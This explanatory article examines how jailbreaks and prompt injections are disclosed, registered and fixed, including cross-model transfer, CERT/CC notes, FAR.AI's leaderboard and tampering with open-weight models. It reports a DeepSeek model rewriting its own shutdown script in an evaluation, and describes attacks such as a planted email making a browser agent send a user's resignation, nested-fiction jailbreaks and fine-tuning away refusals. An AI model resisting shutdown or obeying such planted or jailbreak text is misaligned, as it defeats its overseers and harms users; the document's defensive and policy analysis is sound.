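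David C would treat the model as a component that attackers can always confuse, and design the rest of the system accordingly. He thinks ordinary software, not another model, should limit what the system can do. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could.

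He also recommends marking outside text so that the model is less likely to obey it, and logging enough to notice an attacker's failed early attempts. He is wary of filters for known bad phrases, which can be reworded endlessly, and of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the task without a language model.

### How much of this applies to jailbreaks

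If somebody invented the missing separation, a model could always tell its developer's instructions, its user's requests and outside text apart. The CV trick would stop working, because the model would treat the whole CV as data. But the separation wouldn't affect the man who asked a chatbot for a toxic synthesis, because his request came from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. The model would still have to decide which of a user's instructions to refuse, and it can't decide that just by knowing who wrote them.

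Some jailbreaks do depend on confusion about who is speaking. Williams-King and colleagues note that, for 22 months, users could override the developer's instructions to OpenAI's models with one short sentence telling the model to ignore them. More recently, *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* reports that researchers at a leading machine-learning conference got popular models to explain how to make cocaine, among other things, by exploiting how the models identify the source of their instructions. Better separation between sources of instructions would probably stop many of these attacks, but it would do little against a user who openly asks as himself and wraps the request in a story or a plausible excuse.

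The Common Weakness Enumeration reflects this difference. Its guidance for the prompt injection entry warns that if the main concern is jailbreaking, the root cause might be a different weakness.

Only some of the NCSC's advice applies to jailbreaks. Limiting a model's tools doesn't help when the harm is in the answer itself, and reducing its privileges to the user's doesn't help when the user is the attacker. The warning about lists of bad phrases applies fully, and so does the advice on monitoring, since a person attempting a jailbreak often fails several times before succeeding. A milder version of the suggestion to do without a language model is to offer the riskiest abilities only to customers whose identity the developer has checked.

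### Spam as a third comparison

Email providers have filtered spam for decades without expecting to eliminate it. They track how much spam gets through and how much legitimate mail they block by mistake, and they update their filters as spammers change their wording. They don't assign an identifier to each new misspelling of a drug's name. Comparing jailbreaks to spam is an illustration, not an established position in the debate, though OpenAI has made a similar comparison for prompt injection.

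OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about a browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for its user. The company compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It therefore trained a language model to attack the agent, let it rehearse each attack in a simulator, and trained the agent to resist the attacks that worked. In one of these attacks, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI aims to find such attacks before outsiders do and to make them increasingly hard to carry out.

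The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise scams but only OpenAI can repair its agent. Spam is a better comparison in this respect, because people expect the email provider to filter it. It suits jailbreaks particularly well, because the user is the attacker and training users to resist the attack would be pointless.

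In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) judge filters by recall, the share of attacks they catch, and precision, the share of blocked requests that were attacks. Nearly every jailbreak technique they tried was caught by at least one filter, which suggests that earlier studies overestimated how well these attacks work in practice. But a company that ran every filter at once would also combine their mistakes, and the researchers found room to improve the balance between recall and precision.

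The test also has to change with the attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) simulated the jailbreaks people might have used each day by sampling from a public collection in proportion to users' votes. Different prompts dominated the samples at different times. A filter that scored well on one month's sample could therefore do badly on a later one, and a developer who kept reporting the old score would mislead its customers.

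Spam filtering is a poor model for the most dangerous jailbreaks. An unwanted email usually wastes only a few seconds of its reader's time, so a provider can reasonably judge its filter by the average. But one reliable set of instructions for a nerve agent could matter more than a million successful requests for rude jokes, so a developer would at least have to publish separate jailbreak success rates for each subject.

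### Registering the class, the variant or the rate

If security bodies followed Spectre's example, they would register each variant that needs its own fix. Spectre's variants are fairly easy to separate. KAISER, a patch for the related Meltdown attack, doesn't protect against Spectre. Jailbreaks are harder to separate, because retraining a classifier on one example can block many similar prompts while a slightly different one still works. When an assigner can't tell whether two problems have separate fixes, the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* recommend a single identifier. That would favour one record for a whole technique, such as a type of role-play, over one for each prompt. CERT/CC did roughly this in its 2025 note, which gives two jailbreak techniques separate numbers but doesn't number the individual prompts that use them.

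Even those records would be less useful than Spectre's. A company that reads about a new Spectre variant can install an update, but a hospital that uses a hosted chatbot has nothing to install. OpenAI says it will generally not reserve CVE identifiers for problems on its own servers, although the CVE rules allow entries for hosted services and provide a tag for them. The hospital could use such an entry to decide whether to add its own checks or suspend its use of the chatbot.

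SQL injection flaws in different products get separate CVE records only because there is a secure way to query a database. Under the CVE rules, if products can use another product's functionality securely, each one that fails to do so gets its own identifier. If there is no secure way to use it, they all share one identifier. If nobody can build a jailbreak-proof application on a given model, the rules seem to call for one permanent entry for that model.

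Registering jailbreaks once, as a class, would take little effort and be accurate, but the entry would never list a safe version and would look much the same for every model. It also wouldn't help organisations decide what to do first. Resilient Cyber argues that even a class of problem that will never be fully solved needs a standard way to describe severity, so that organisations can prioritise.

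If jailbreaks are like spam, it makes sense to measure how often they succeed rather than give each one an identifier. The CVE catalogue already tends not to give identifiers to evasions of detection tools. In March 2026, for example, it listed CVE-2026-0866 as rejected because the technique was "an obfuscation method" that bypassed no security control, according to the rejection text quoted in Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-0866* (2026). A jailbreak does get past a control, so the precedent isn't exact. The CVE Program's 2024 rules made an exception for products that explicitly claim to detect a specific pattern and then fail to. The current rules omit this exception, so it is harder to argue that a missed jailbreak counts as a vulnerability because of what the developer advertised.

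Of the three approaches, a rate best fits ordinary jailbreaks, which are numerous, similar and short-lived. But a monthly measurement won't alert a developer to a universal jailbreak for biological weapons posted that morning. The developer needs a report it can act on the same day, whether or not the jailbreak ever gets an identifying number.

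## What happens when one jailbreak works on many companies' models?

When somebody posts a universal jailbreak for one chatbot, the developers of all the others have to find out whether it works on theirs too. A universal jailbreak works on many requests. An attack transfers if it was made for one model but also works on another, often from a different company. A jailbreak that unlocks almost everything on one chatbot might fail on all the rest, and a trick that works on every chatbot might extract only a single recipe.

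Transfer causes more trouble for the vulnerability process, which assumes that every bug has a product and every product has a maker.

### From open models to closed ones

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration that jailbreaks can transfer from one model to another. The researchers used an automated search to produce strings of text that made small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, comply with forbidden requests. They then attached the same strings to 388 harmful requests and sent them to commercial models whose inner workings they couldn't see.

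| Model | Company | Complied with the request alone | Complied with at least one string attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 0% | 66.0% |

The rates in the last column are higher partly because the attacker could try several strings on each request. The best single string worked on GPT-4 about 35% of the time. An answer also counted as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the task, whether or not its instructions were correct. Still, these rates are high for models that weren't used in the search, which ran only on the small open models.

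Claude 2 was the exception, with a low attack success rate. Zou and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's chat website screened messages before they reached the model, which would partly explain this. With some manual work, they got past the suspected screening in at least one case.

### Why jailbreaks carry over

One explanation is that the developers of Vicuna, one of the open models in the study, had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it probably picked up some of ChatGPT's weaknesses. That fits the high rate for GPT-3.5 but doesn't explain the results for Google's and Anthropic's models. For those, Zou and colleagues suggested that models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses.

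Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested a more precise version of this idea on 20 open-weight models. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from each model to every combination. They also needed a measure of how alike two models are that didn't depend on what the models refuse, so they used 10,000 harmless prompts. A language model converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and prompts that the model treats as similar get similar numbers. For every prompt, the researchers listed the 100 others that each model placed closest to it. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs for models A and B, their similarity is

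$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Two models that agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt would score 50/150, or one third.

When two models were very similar, jailbreaks that worked strongly on one reliably worked on the other. Some pairs of dissimilar models were also vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, so similarity can't fully explain why jailbreaks transfer.

The researchers then made models more alike by training one on another's answers to 52,000 harmless questions. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more effective against the model it had imitated, even though the imitator's training data included none of that model's responses to harmful requests. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it comes from only three pairs of fairly small models that weren't protected by classifiers.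 Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should rely more on safeguards outside the model, such as Anthropic's classifiers, because an imitator can inherit the weaknesses of safeguards trained into the model itself.

### Whether transfer survives newer safeguards

The 2023 results probably overstate how well such attacks transfer today. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack image tuned on a small open model. The image barely changed how often GPT-5 complied with harmful requests, and it didn't help against Claude Sonnet 4.5 either. However, the commercial models were much larger than the open one, and tuning the image on a larger model might have produced a better attack.

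*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks that beat the most robust models transferred to other models at rates of 44% to 81%, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, every other company most needs to see reports about the best-defended chatbot, while a report about the worst-defended one may be useful only to its maker.

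### How CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks of eight services

In April 2025, CERT/CC published a note, VU#667211, on two jailbreaks that worked on most of the big chatbots. David Kuszmar reported the first, nicknamed "Inception", which places one fictional scenario inside another. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which gets a model to discuss how it should not reply.

CERT/CC listed eight services as affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. It listed the same services, except Meta AI, for the second jailbreak. Almost identical wording worked on each service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems". It rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own but thought their reach across services raised the risk.

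CERT/CC notified the companies at different times. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI heard on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X, which CERT/CC listed as the vendor of Grok, on 8 April. CERT/CC published on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days' notice and X had 17. Microsoft isn't in the table of vendors, although Copilot is on both lists.

The note doesn't make clear what the companies did. CERT/CC wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services, but it didn't name them. The only statement in its table is from DeepSeek, which rejected the label of vulnerability. CERT/CC then marked DeepSeek "Not Affected" by Inception, but still listed it among the affected services in the text. The other six companies in the table have the status "Unknown".

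The note lists no CVE identifier for either jailbreak. In the machine-readable version, which security software can import automatically, CERT/CC identifies both entries only by its own VU number. The format has no status for "unknown", so that version lists only DeepSeek's product, which it marks as not affected. A hospital that relied on the automatic feed would not learn that any chatbot was affected.

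CERT/CC had a much simpler case three months earlier, when Kuszmar reported a jailbreak of one company's product. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes how CERT/CC staff reproduced the attack. ChatGPT deleted their prompt for violating its policies but still answered it. CERT/CC told OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published on 30 January, by which time OpenAI had mitigated the problem. The vendor table in that note also has no statement from OpenAI, although the text quotes one, so the blanks in the later table may not mean much. Still, readers of the ChatGPT note could tell that OpenAI had acted, while readers of VU#667211 couldn't tell which of the eight services were still vulnerable to the two techniques it described.

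0DIN, a bounty programme that Mozilla founded in 2024, also files one record per technique. One of its entries covers models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral under a single severity rating, "Low". Using one record avoids duplicates, but a single rating can't show any differences in how reliably the technique works on each model.

### The same attacks on four models

Those differences can be very large. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares the safeguards on four leading models. Adam Gleave was on the team and also co-wrote the article arguing that jailbreak disclosure is broken.

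The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Of these, 1,000 were random combinations, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The researchers first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of a domain's requests, they tested it on 24 more, and if it passed again, they tested it on the domain's full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the full set in at least one domain.

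| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Running the same attacks on all four models also tested whether the attacks transfer. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, but none were universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the results of the prompt injection contest, in which attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Timm and colleagues attribute the difference to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI.

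The team also thinks the ideas behind jailbreaks transfer between models better than the exact wording does. Companies block prompts that circulate widely, so the team rewrote published techniques instead of copying them. A company can also fix jailbreaks in one subject without fixing them in others. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal biology jailbreaks that the expert's attacks had found on Grok 4.3, but in every other domain it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

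The test has important limits. The attacks were fixed in advance and didn't adapt to a model's replies. Gleave said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*) that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The researchers used only the chat interface, so the models had no tools to act with. They checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether the answers were correct or would have helped an attacker much. Their automated judges missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had also labelled, so the true counts may be higher. The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

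### Why AISI broke a model that FAR.AI didn't

A few days before FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long agentic tasks, such as developing exploits, and seemed to leave its abilities intact.

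These results are compatible. AISI's experts could change their attack after each failure, whereas FAR.AI sent prepared prompts. AISI also had inside access to OpenAI's safeguards, including the exact wording of its policies and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. By the time FAR.AI ran its test, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

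The $14,000 figure is therefore a statistical lower bound only on the cost of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol by trying random combinations from one toolkit. Even that bound could be wrong by chance: if one combination in 500 worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about one time in seven. A few hours of an expert's time costs far less than $14,000, although an outside expert would lack AISI's inside view.

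OpenAI doesn't say whether AISI's jailbreaks also worked on other companies' models. If attacks on the strongest models tend to work on other companies' models too, those companies would want to know.

### Repairing a flaw that nobody owns

Software makers have dealt with shared bugs for a long time. In 2020, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) published *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* for bugs that affect many companies at once. Earlier guidance had mostly assumed one finder and one vendor, according to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*. HackerOne's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* summarises practices that include limiting everyone's exposure, reacting quickly if details leak early, and bringing in a coordinator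 where appropriate.

Suppose Quillbook and forty competing billing programs use the same free library to turn invoices into PDF files, and a researcher finds a bug in the library. The library's maintainers are responsible for the bug, so they fix it once and publish a new version. One CVE identifier covers the bug. Some of the 41 firms will be slow to update, but each knows what to install, and a customer can ask which version a program contains.

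Jailbreaks transfer because models learn similar tendencies from similar data and training, much as Spectre affected many chips because they shared a design technique. No single maintainer can correct these tendencies for everyone, as one could with a shared library. A fix for one model may not even work on another from the same company. OpenAI's newer classifiers read a model's internal activity, which differs between models, so the company has to train them separately for each one. Companies can still share the report and some examples of the jailbreak, which each can use to retrain its own classifiers.

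Simpler defences, which change a model's input or context but not its internals, may be easier to share. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied such defences on 82 models from 24 providers. They chose the best defence for a few models, then gave every other model the defence chosen for the one it most resembled in behaviour. This worked 4.1% better than borrowing from a model by the same company, and three well-chosen models were enough to cover the whole group. A developer looking for a quick fix might therefore do better to borrow from a competitor whose model behaves similarly than from its own older product. The study included older systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Defences of this kind are also unlikely to replace a trained classifier.

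Companies also finish their repairs at different times. Suppose a researcher reports one jailbreak to three companies on 1 March. The first retrains its classifier by 12 March, the second plans to wait for a new model in May, and the third never replies. If she publishes on 12 March, she gives attackers a technique that still works on two chatbots. If she waits for all three, she may never publish, and she loses the threat of publication that puts pressure on slow companies. Coordinators often set a fixed publication date, but this would expose any company that misses it.

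Hosted chatbots make part of this easier because a fix reaches every user at once, with nothing to install. Attackers also can't compare the old and new code to work out what changed, as they can when a program on their own computers is patched. A company can therefore fix a jailbreak quietly while the researcher waits for the other companies to fix theirs.

The greater difficulty is that a fix by only some companies protects people much less than it would in software. If 30 of the 41 billing firms fix the PDF bug, their customers are safe from it whatever the other 11 do, because a thief who wants one firm's invoices has to break into the program that holds them. But someone who wants instructions for a toxic chemical can use any chatbot capable of providing them. If three companies block his jailbreak, he can use it on a fourth company's model, and the people he means to harm are hardly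 safer.

Researchers have differed in how much they publish about these jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, then published their whole method, arguing that any dedicated team would eventually discover it. They expected their printed examples to stop working but weren't sure that anyone could fix the underlying problem. FAR.AI gave the companies its full report in advance and published a version without the operational details, which governments and established security researchers can request. The published version ranks the four chatbots, which tells attackers which one to try first, but they could learn that by trying all four. The ranking also puts public pressure on the slower companies without giving anyone a working prompt, so FAR.AI's approach is better for a jailbreak that some companies haven't fixed.

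FAR.AI was testing only four companies' current models, so it knew whom to tell. A researcher who finds a jailbreak by chance may not know which other models it affects. This is one reason for proposals to create a central body that would pass reports to every developer. Even an experienced coordinator can struggle with this, as CERT/CC's staggered notices suggest.

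## What can be fixed once a model's weights are public?

A developer can fix a hosted chatbot by retraining the model, updating its classifier or closing accounts, because the developer controls every copy that people use. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI have published some of their best models this way, and OpenAI has published gpt-oss.

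If someone finds a jailbreak for a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek can still fix it on its own website. But it can't recall the copies on other people's computers, and those copies keep their old parameters even if the company publishes better versions. They also come without the website's classifiers, and the people running them have no accounts that DeepSeek could close. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, concludes that developers lose these options permanently when they release the weights.

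A provider's guardrails can make a large difference, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The evaluation tested the model's own conduct, not jailbreaks.

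### How easily people remove refusals

People who download a model can also change it, and a short run of further training can undo much of its refusal training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which defends open release, cites AISI's finding that this takes only minutes and a few dozen training examples.

Removing a model's safeguards used to take an expert. The NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes free software that now automates it, and quotes the head of an AI security company who says a $400 laptop is enough. Larger models cost more to alter. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for Z.ai's 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3.

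Lack of skill is less of an obstacle to using a model without safeguards than it was, because many users can get a copy that someone else has already altered. In May 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards themselves, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers.

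The most systematic test is *TamperBench*, in which Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Some alterations damage a model so badly that its answers are useless, so they counted only versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

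Every one of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 in its worst case. All were small, with up to about 8 billion parameters, but two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, were just as easy to alter in preliminary tests. Even training on harmless material weakened refusals somewhat, so a hospital that trains a model on its own paperwork could make it less safe without meaning to. An important limit of the score is that a convincing answer about a nerve agent may still be wrong.

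### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and its successors

An attacker may not need to alter the model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that FAR.AI published in May 2026. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made plainly, but three jailbreaks that require no expertise in machine learning succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

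The three jailbreaks took between about 15 minutes and about two and a half hours of work. Somebody had already shared the fastest one on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas some attacks on Anthropic's classifiers made the model's answers much less accurate.

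A new release is an open-weight developer's only chance to fix a known jailbreak for everyone who downloads the model, but DeepSeek left one unfixed in its new release. Open weights only partly explain this, because Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have used a classifier to block a jailbreak that was already public.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long AISI's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for different systems. They jailbroke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed models, but in about the same time as less protected closed models.

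Newer tests show that an open-weight model can resist jailbreaks reasonably well and still help attackers. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried 30 public jailbreaks on the model, using 30 openly malicious cyber requests. The model refused most of the requests even with the best jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits, without a malicious framing. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone running their own copy can remove the refusals.

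The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a stronger model than GLM-5.2, behaved similarly to GLM-5.2. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and it completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. Users don't need to jailbreak a model that helps when asked, so a low jailbreak rate would be a misleading measure of how safe these models are.

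### Old software, old routers and copied libraries

Security teams are used to products that go unpatched for years. Suppose the maker of the billing program Quillbook stopped supporting an old edition in 2022, and a researcher now finds a vulnerability in it. The maker still has the source code and could issue an emergency patch. If it won't, firms using the old edition can move to a newer one.

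Many cheap home routers never get an update. But a router is a physical object on somebody's network, so the owner can unplug it, and the internet provider can block the traffic that attacks it or send a replacement.

A free library copied into thousands of products is harder to deal with, because some of the products' makers won't know they are using it. Still, security teams can scan products for the old version and rebuild them with the fixed one.

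DeepSeek can publish a safer version of an open-weight model, just as Quillbook's maker can publish a new edition. Firms that run the old Quillbook have a good reason to update, because they would lose their own invoices if they didn't. But a person who downloaded a model to get help with a weapon has good reason to keep the old copy. That copy can run offline, so no provider can block it and no scanner will find it. Hugging Face could remove altered models from its site, but the developer of one tool for removing safeguards told NPR that he is already working to keep the tool available if that happens.

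Defenders against cyberattacks can at least repair the systems the model would attack. AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. A bank that fixes its software in that time is safer from every copy of the next open model, altered or not. Defenders have no similar remedy for instructions on making a toxic chemical.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

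Because developers can't repair a published model, some researchers want to make models safer before release, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Refusals only hide information a model has learned, so removing them from a model that never learned how to make a pathogen shouldn't reveal much.

The best-known attempt is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, which produced pairs of 6.9-billion-parameter models, some trained on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Researchers measure a filtered model's resistance by how many training steps, or small adjustments to the parameters, an attacker needs to teach it the missing material. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says that curating the data makes models about ten times more resistant to tampering. He adds that current techniques resist tampering for only "a few dozen, maybe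 a couple hundred at best" steps.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues questioned whether filtering caused the resistance in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). They trained the filtered and unfiltered models for 293 steps on questions about hazardous biology, then tested them on those questions and new ones. They then repeated the attack after making a change that took little compute and altered how quickly each model learned, but not its answers.

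| Model under attack | Correct on the training questions | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Filtering out dangerous material seems to protect the model in its original form. Once changed, however, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one had. The unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous material, but when slowed down, it did slightly worse on new questions than the original filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering.

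That conclusion is a little strong for the evidence. The faster-learning filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one on new questions, though this gap could be chance because each attack was run only three times. The experiment also covers only one pair of models and one short attack. But attackers can choose the form of their attack, so a developer shouldn't rely on measured resistance that disappears after an easy change.

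Filtering has other limits. An attacker can supply missing facts in the prompt, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, and a capable model may be able to use them. It also isn't clear how precisely developers can filter. A developer might delete papers on a few pathogens without much loss, but finding a security flaw in a program takes the same skills whether the person plans to fix it or exploit it. Filtering therefore probably suits biology better than hacking.

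### Training that resists tampering

Another approach is to train the model so that attempts to remove its safeguards either fail or ruin the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes one such method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), as promising but early-stage. TAR did better than most in the TamperBench tests. One published model that used it had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version. But it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version, and answers in the wrong format accounted for only about 0.08 of that drop. Few people would choose a model that is so much less capable.

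Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences of this kind to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. In the best case, a carefully tuned defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This might protect a company that has a few bad examples in its own training data, but it doesn't help against somebody who can choose all the data and keep training until the attack works.

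"Unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge after training, has had similar trouble. It tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and researchers have broken leading methods by training the model on as few as ten examples. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands of training steps, but when other teams attack them, the best withstand only several hundred. Nasr and colleagues found the same gap between developers' reports and other teams' tests in defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

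### Testing the worst altered version

A developer can also test how dangerous a model would be without its refusals, on the assumption that people will remove them. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company did this for gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, and another to solve hacking challenges. It then compared these versions with its own and other companies' models. The gpt-oss versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" level for biological risk.

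This test is a better basis for a release decision than any jailbreak test, because it assumes the model's refusals offer no protection. But the result depends on how hard the developer tries and on the methods available at the time, while an attacker can apply later methods to the same weights. Such tests are also rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported them before release.

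Chinese developers have recently become more cautious. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at hacking, then published them. Vonk cites a later test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had judged too dangerous to release publicly. Two weeks was enough time to test and strengthen the safeguards, but anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

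DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026 with a policy that requires separate approval for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. Liu (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet Yicai (*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*) that the company will remove its website's guardrails when it tests models proposed for open release. It will sort these models into three levels in each area of risk. A model weaker than the best existing open one needs only an ordinary safety assessment. One that matches or beats the best open model needs extra analysis and approval from an ethics committee. If it also matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek must document an adequate safety margin before publishing the weights.

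Testing without guardrails is the right starting point, but this test is easier to pass than OpenAI's unless DeepSeek also trains the model to be as harmful as possible. The lowest level is defined relative to the best existing open model, so a dangerous release by another company would make it easier for DeepSeek's next model to qualify for it.

### Is "jailbreak" the right word?

DeepSeek publishes its weights mostly under the MIT licence, which lets people modify them. Someone who removes the refusals from a copy on their own computer controls the whole system, so they haven't tricked anyone or got around an operator's rules. On this view, "jailbreak" is the wrong word, and nothing they do to their copy could exploit a vulnerability in it.

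Changing a model's parameters doesn't seem to count as a jailbreak, because a jailbreak is an input. The comparison with iPhones doesn't justify the word either, because Apple had locked the phones that owners jailbroke, and it kept repairing the locks.

But most people who use an open-weight model don't control it. They reach it through DeepSeek's website, a cloud company or a business's chatbot, such as a pharmacy's customer-service bot. If the pharmacy hasn't added a classifier, the refusals built into the model may be the only thing stopping a customer from getting instructions for a toxic chemical. A customer who gets past them has jailbroken the chatbot in the same sense as someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT. FAR.AI's testers jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro this way, as customers of a hosted service.

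The company hosting the model can fix these jailbreaks, but its developer may not be able to. The pharmacy can switch to a newer version or add an outside filter, such as the small open-weight classifier that the French company Mistral released in 2026. However, DeepSeek has no list of everyone who runs its models, so it is hard to tell the pharmacy about a problem. Some hosts may not want to know. In the blog post *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics*, the hosting company Fireworks AI advertises that a version of the model refused none of 840 security tasks. Other hosts have removed the safeguards themselves, so their customers have none to defeat. Vicens's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports that researchers found hundreds of installations with the safeguards removed.

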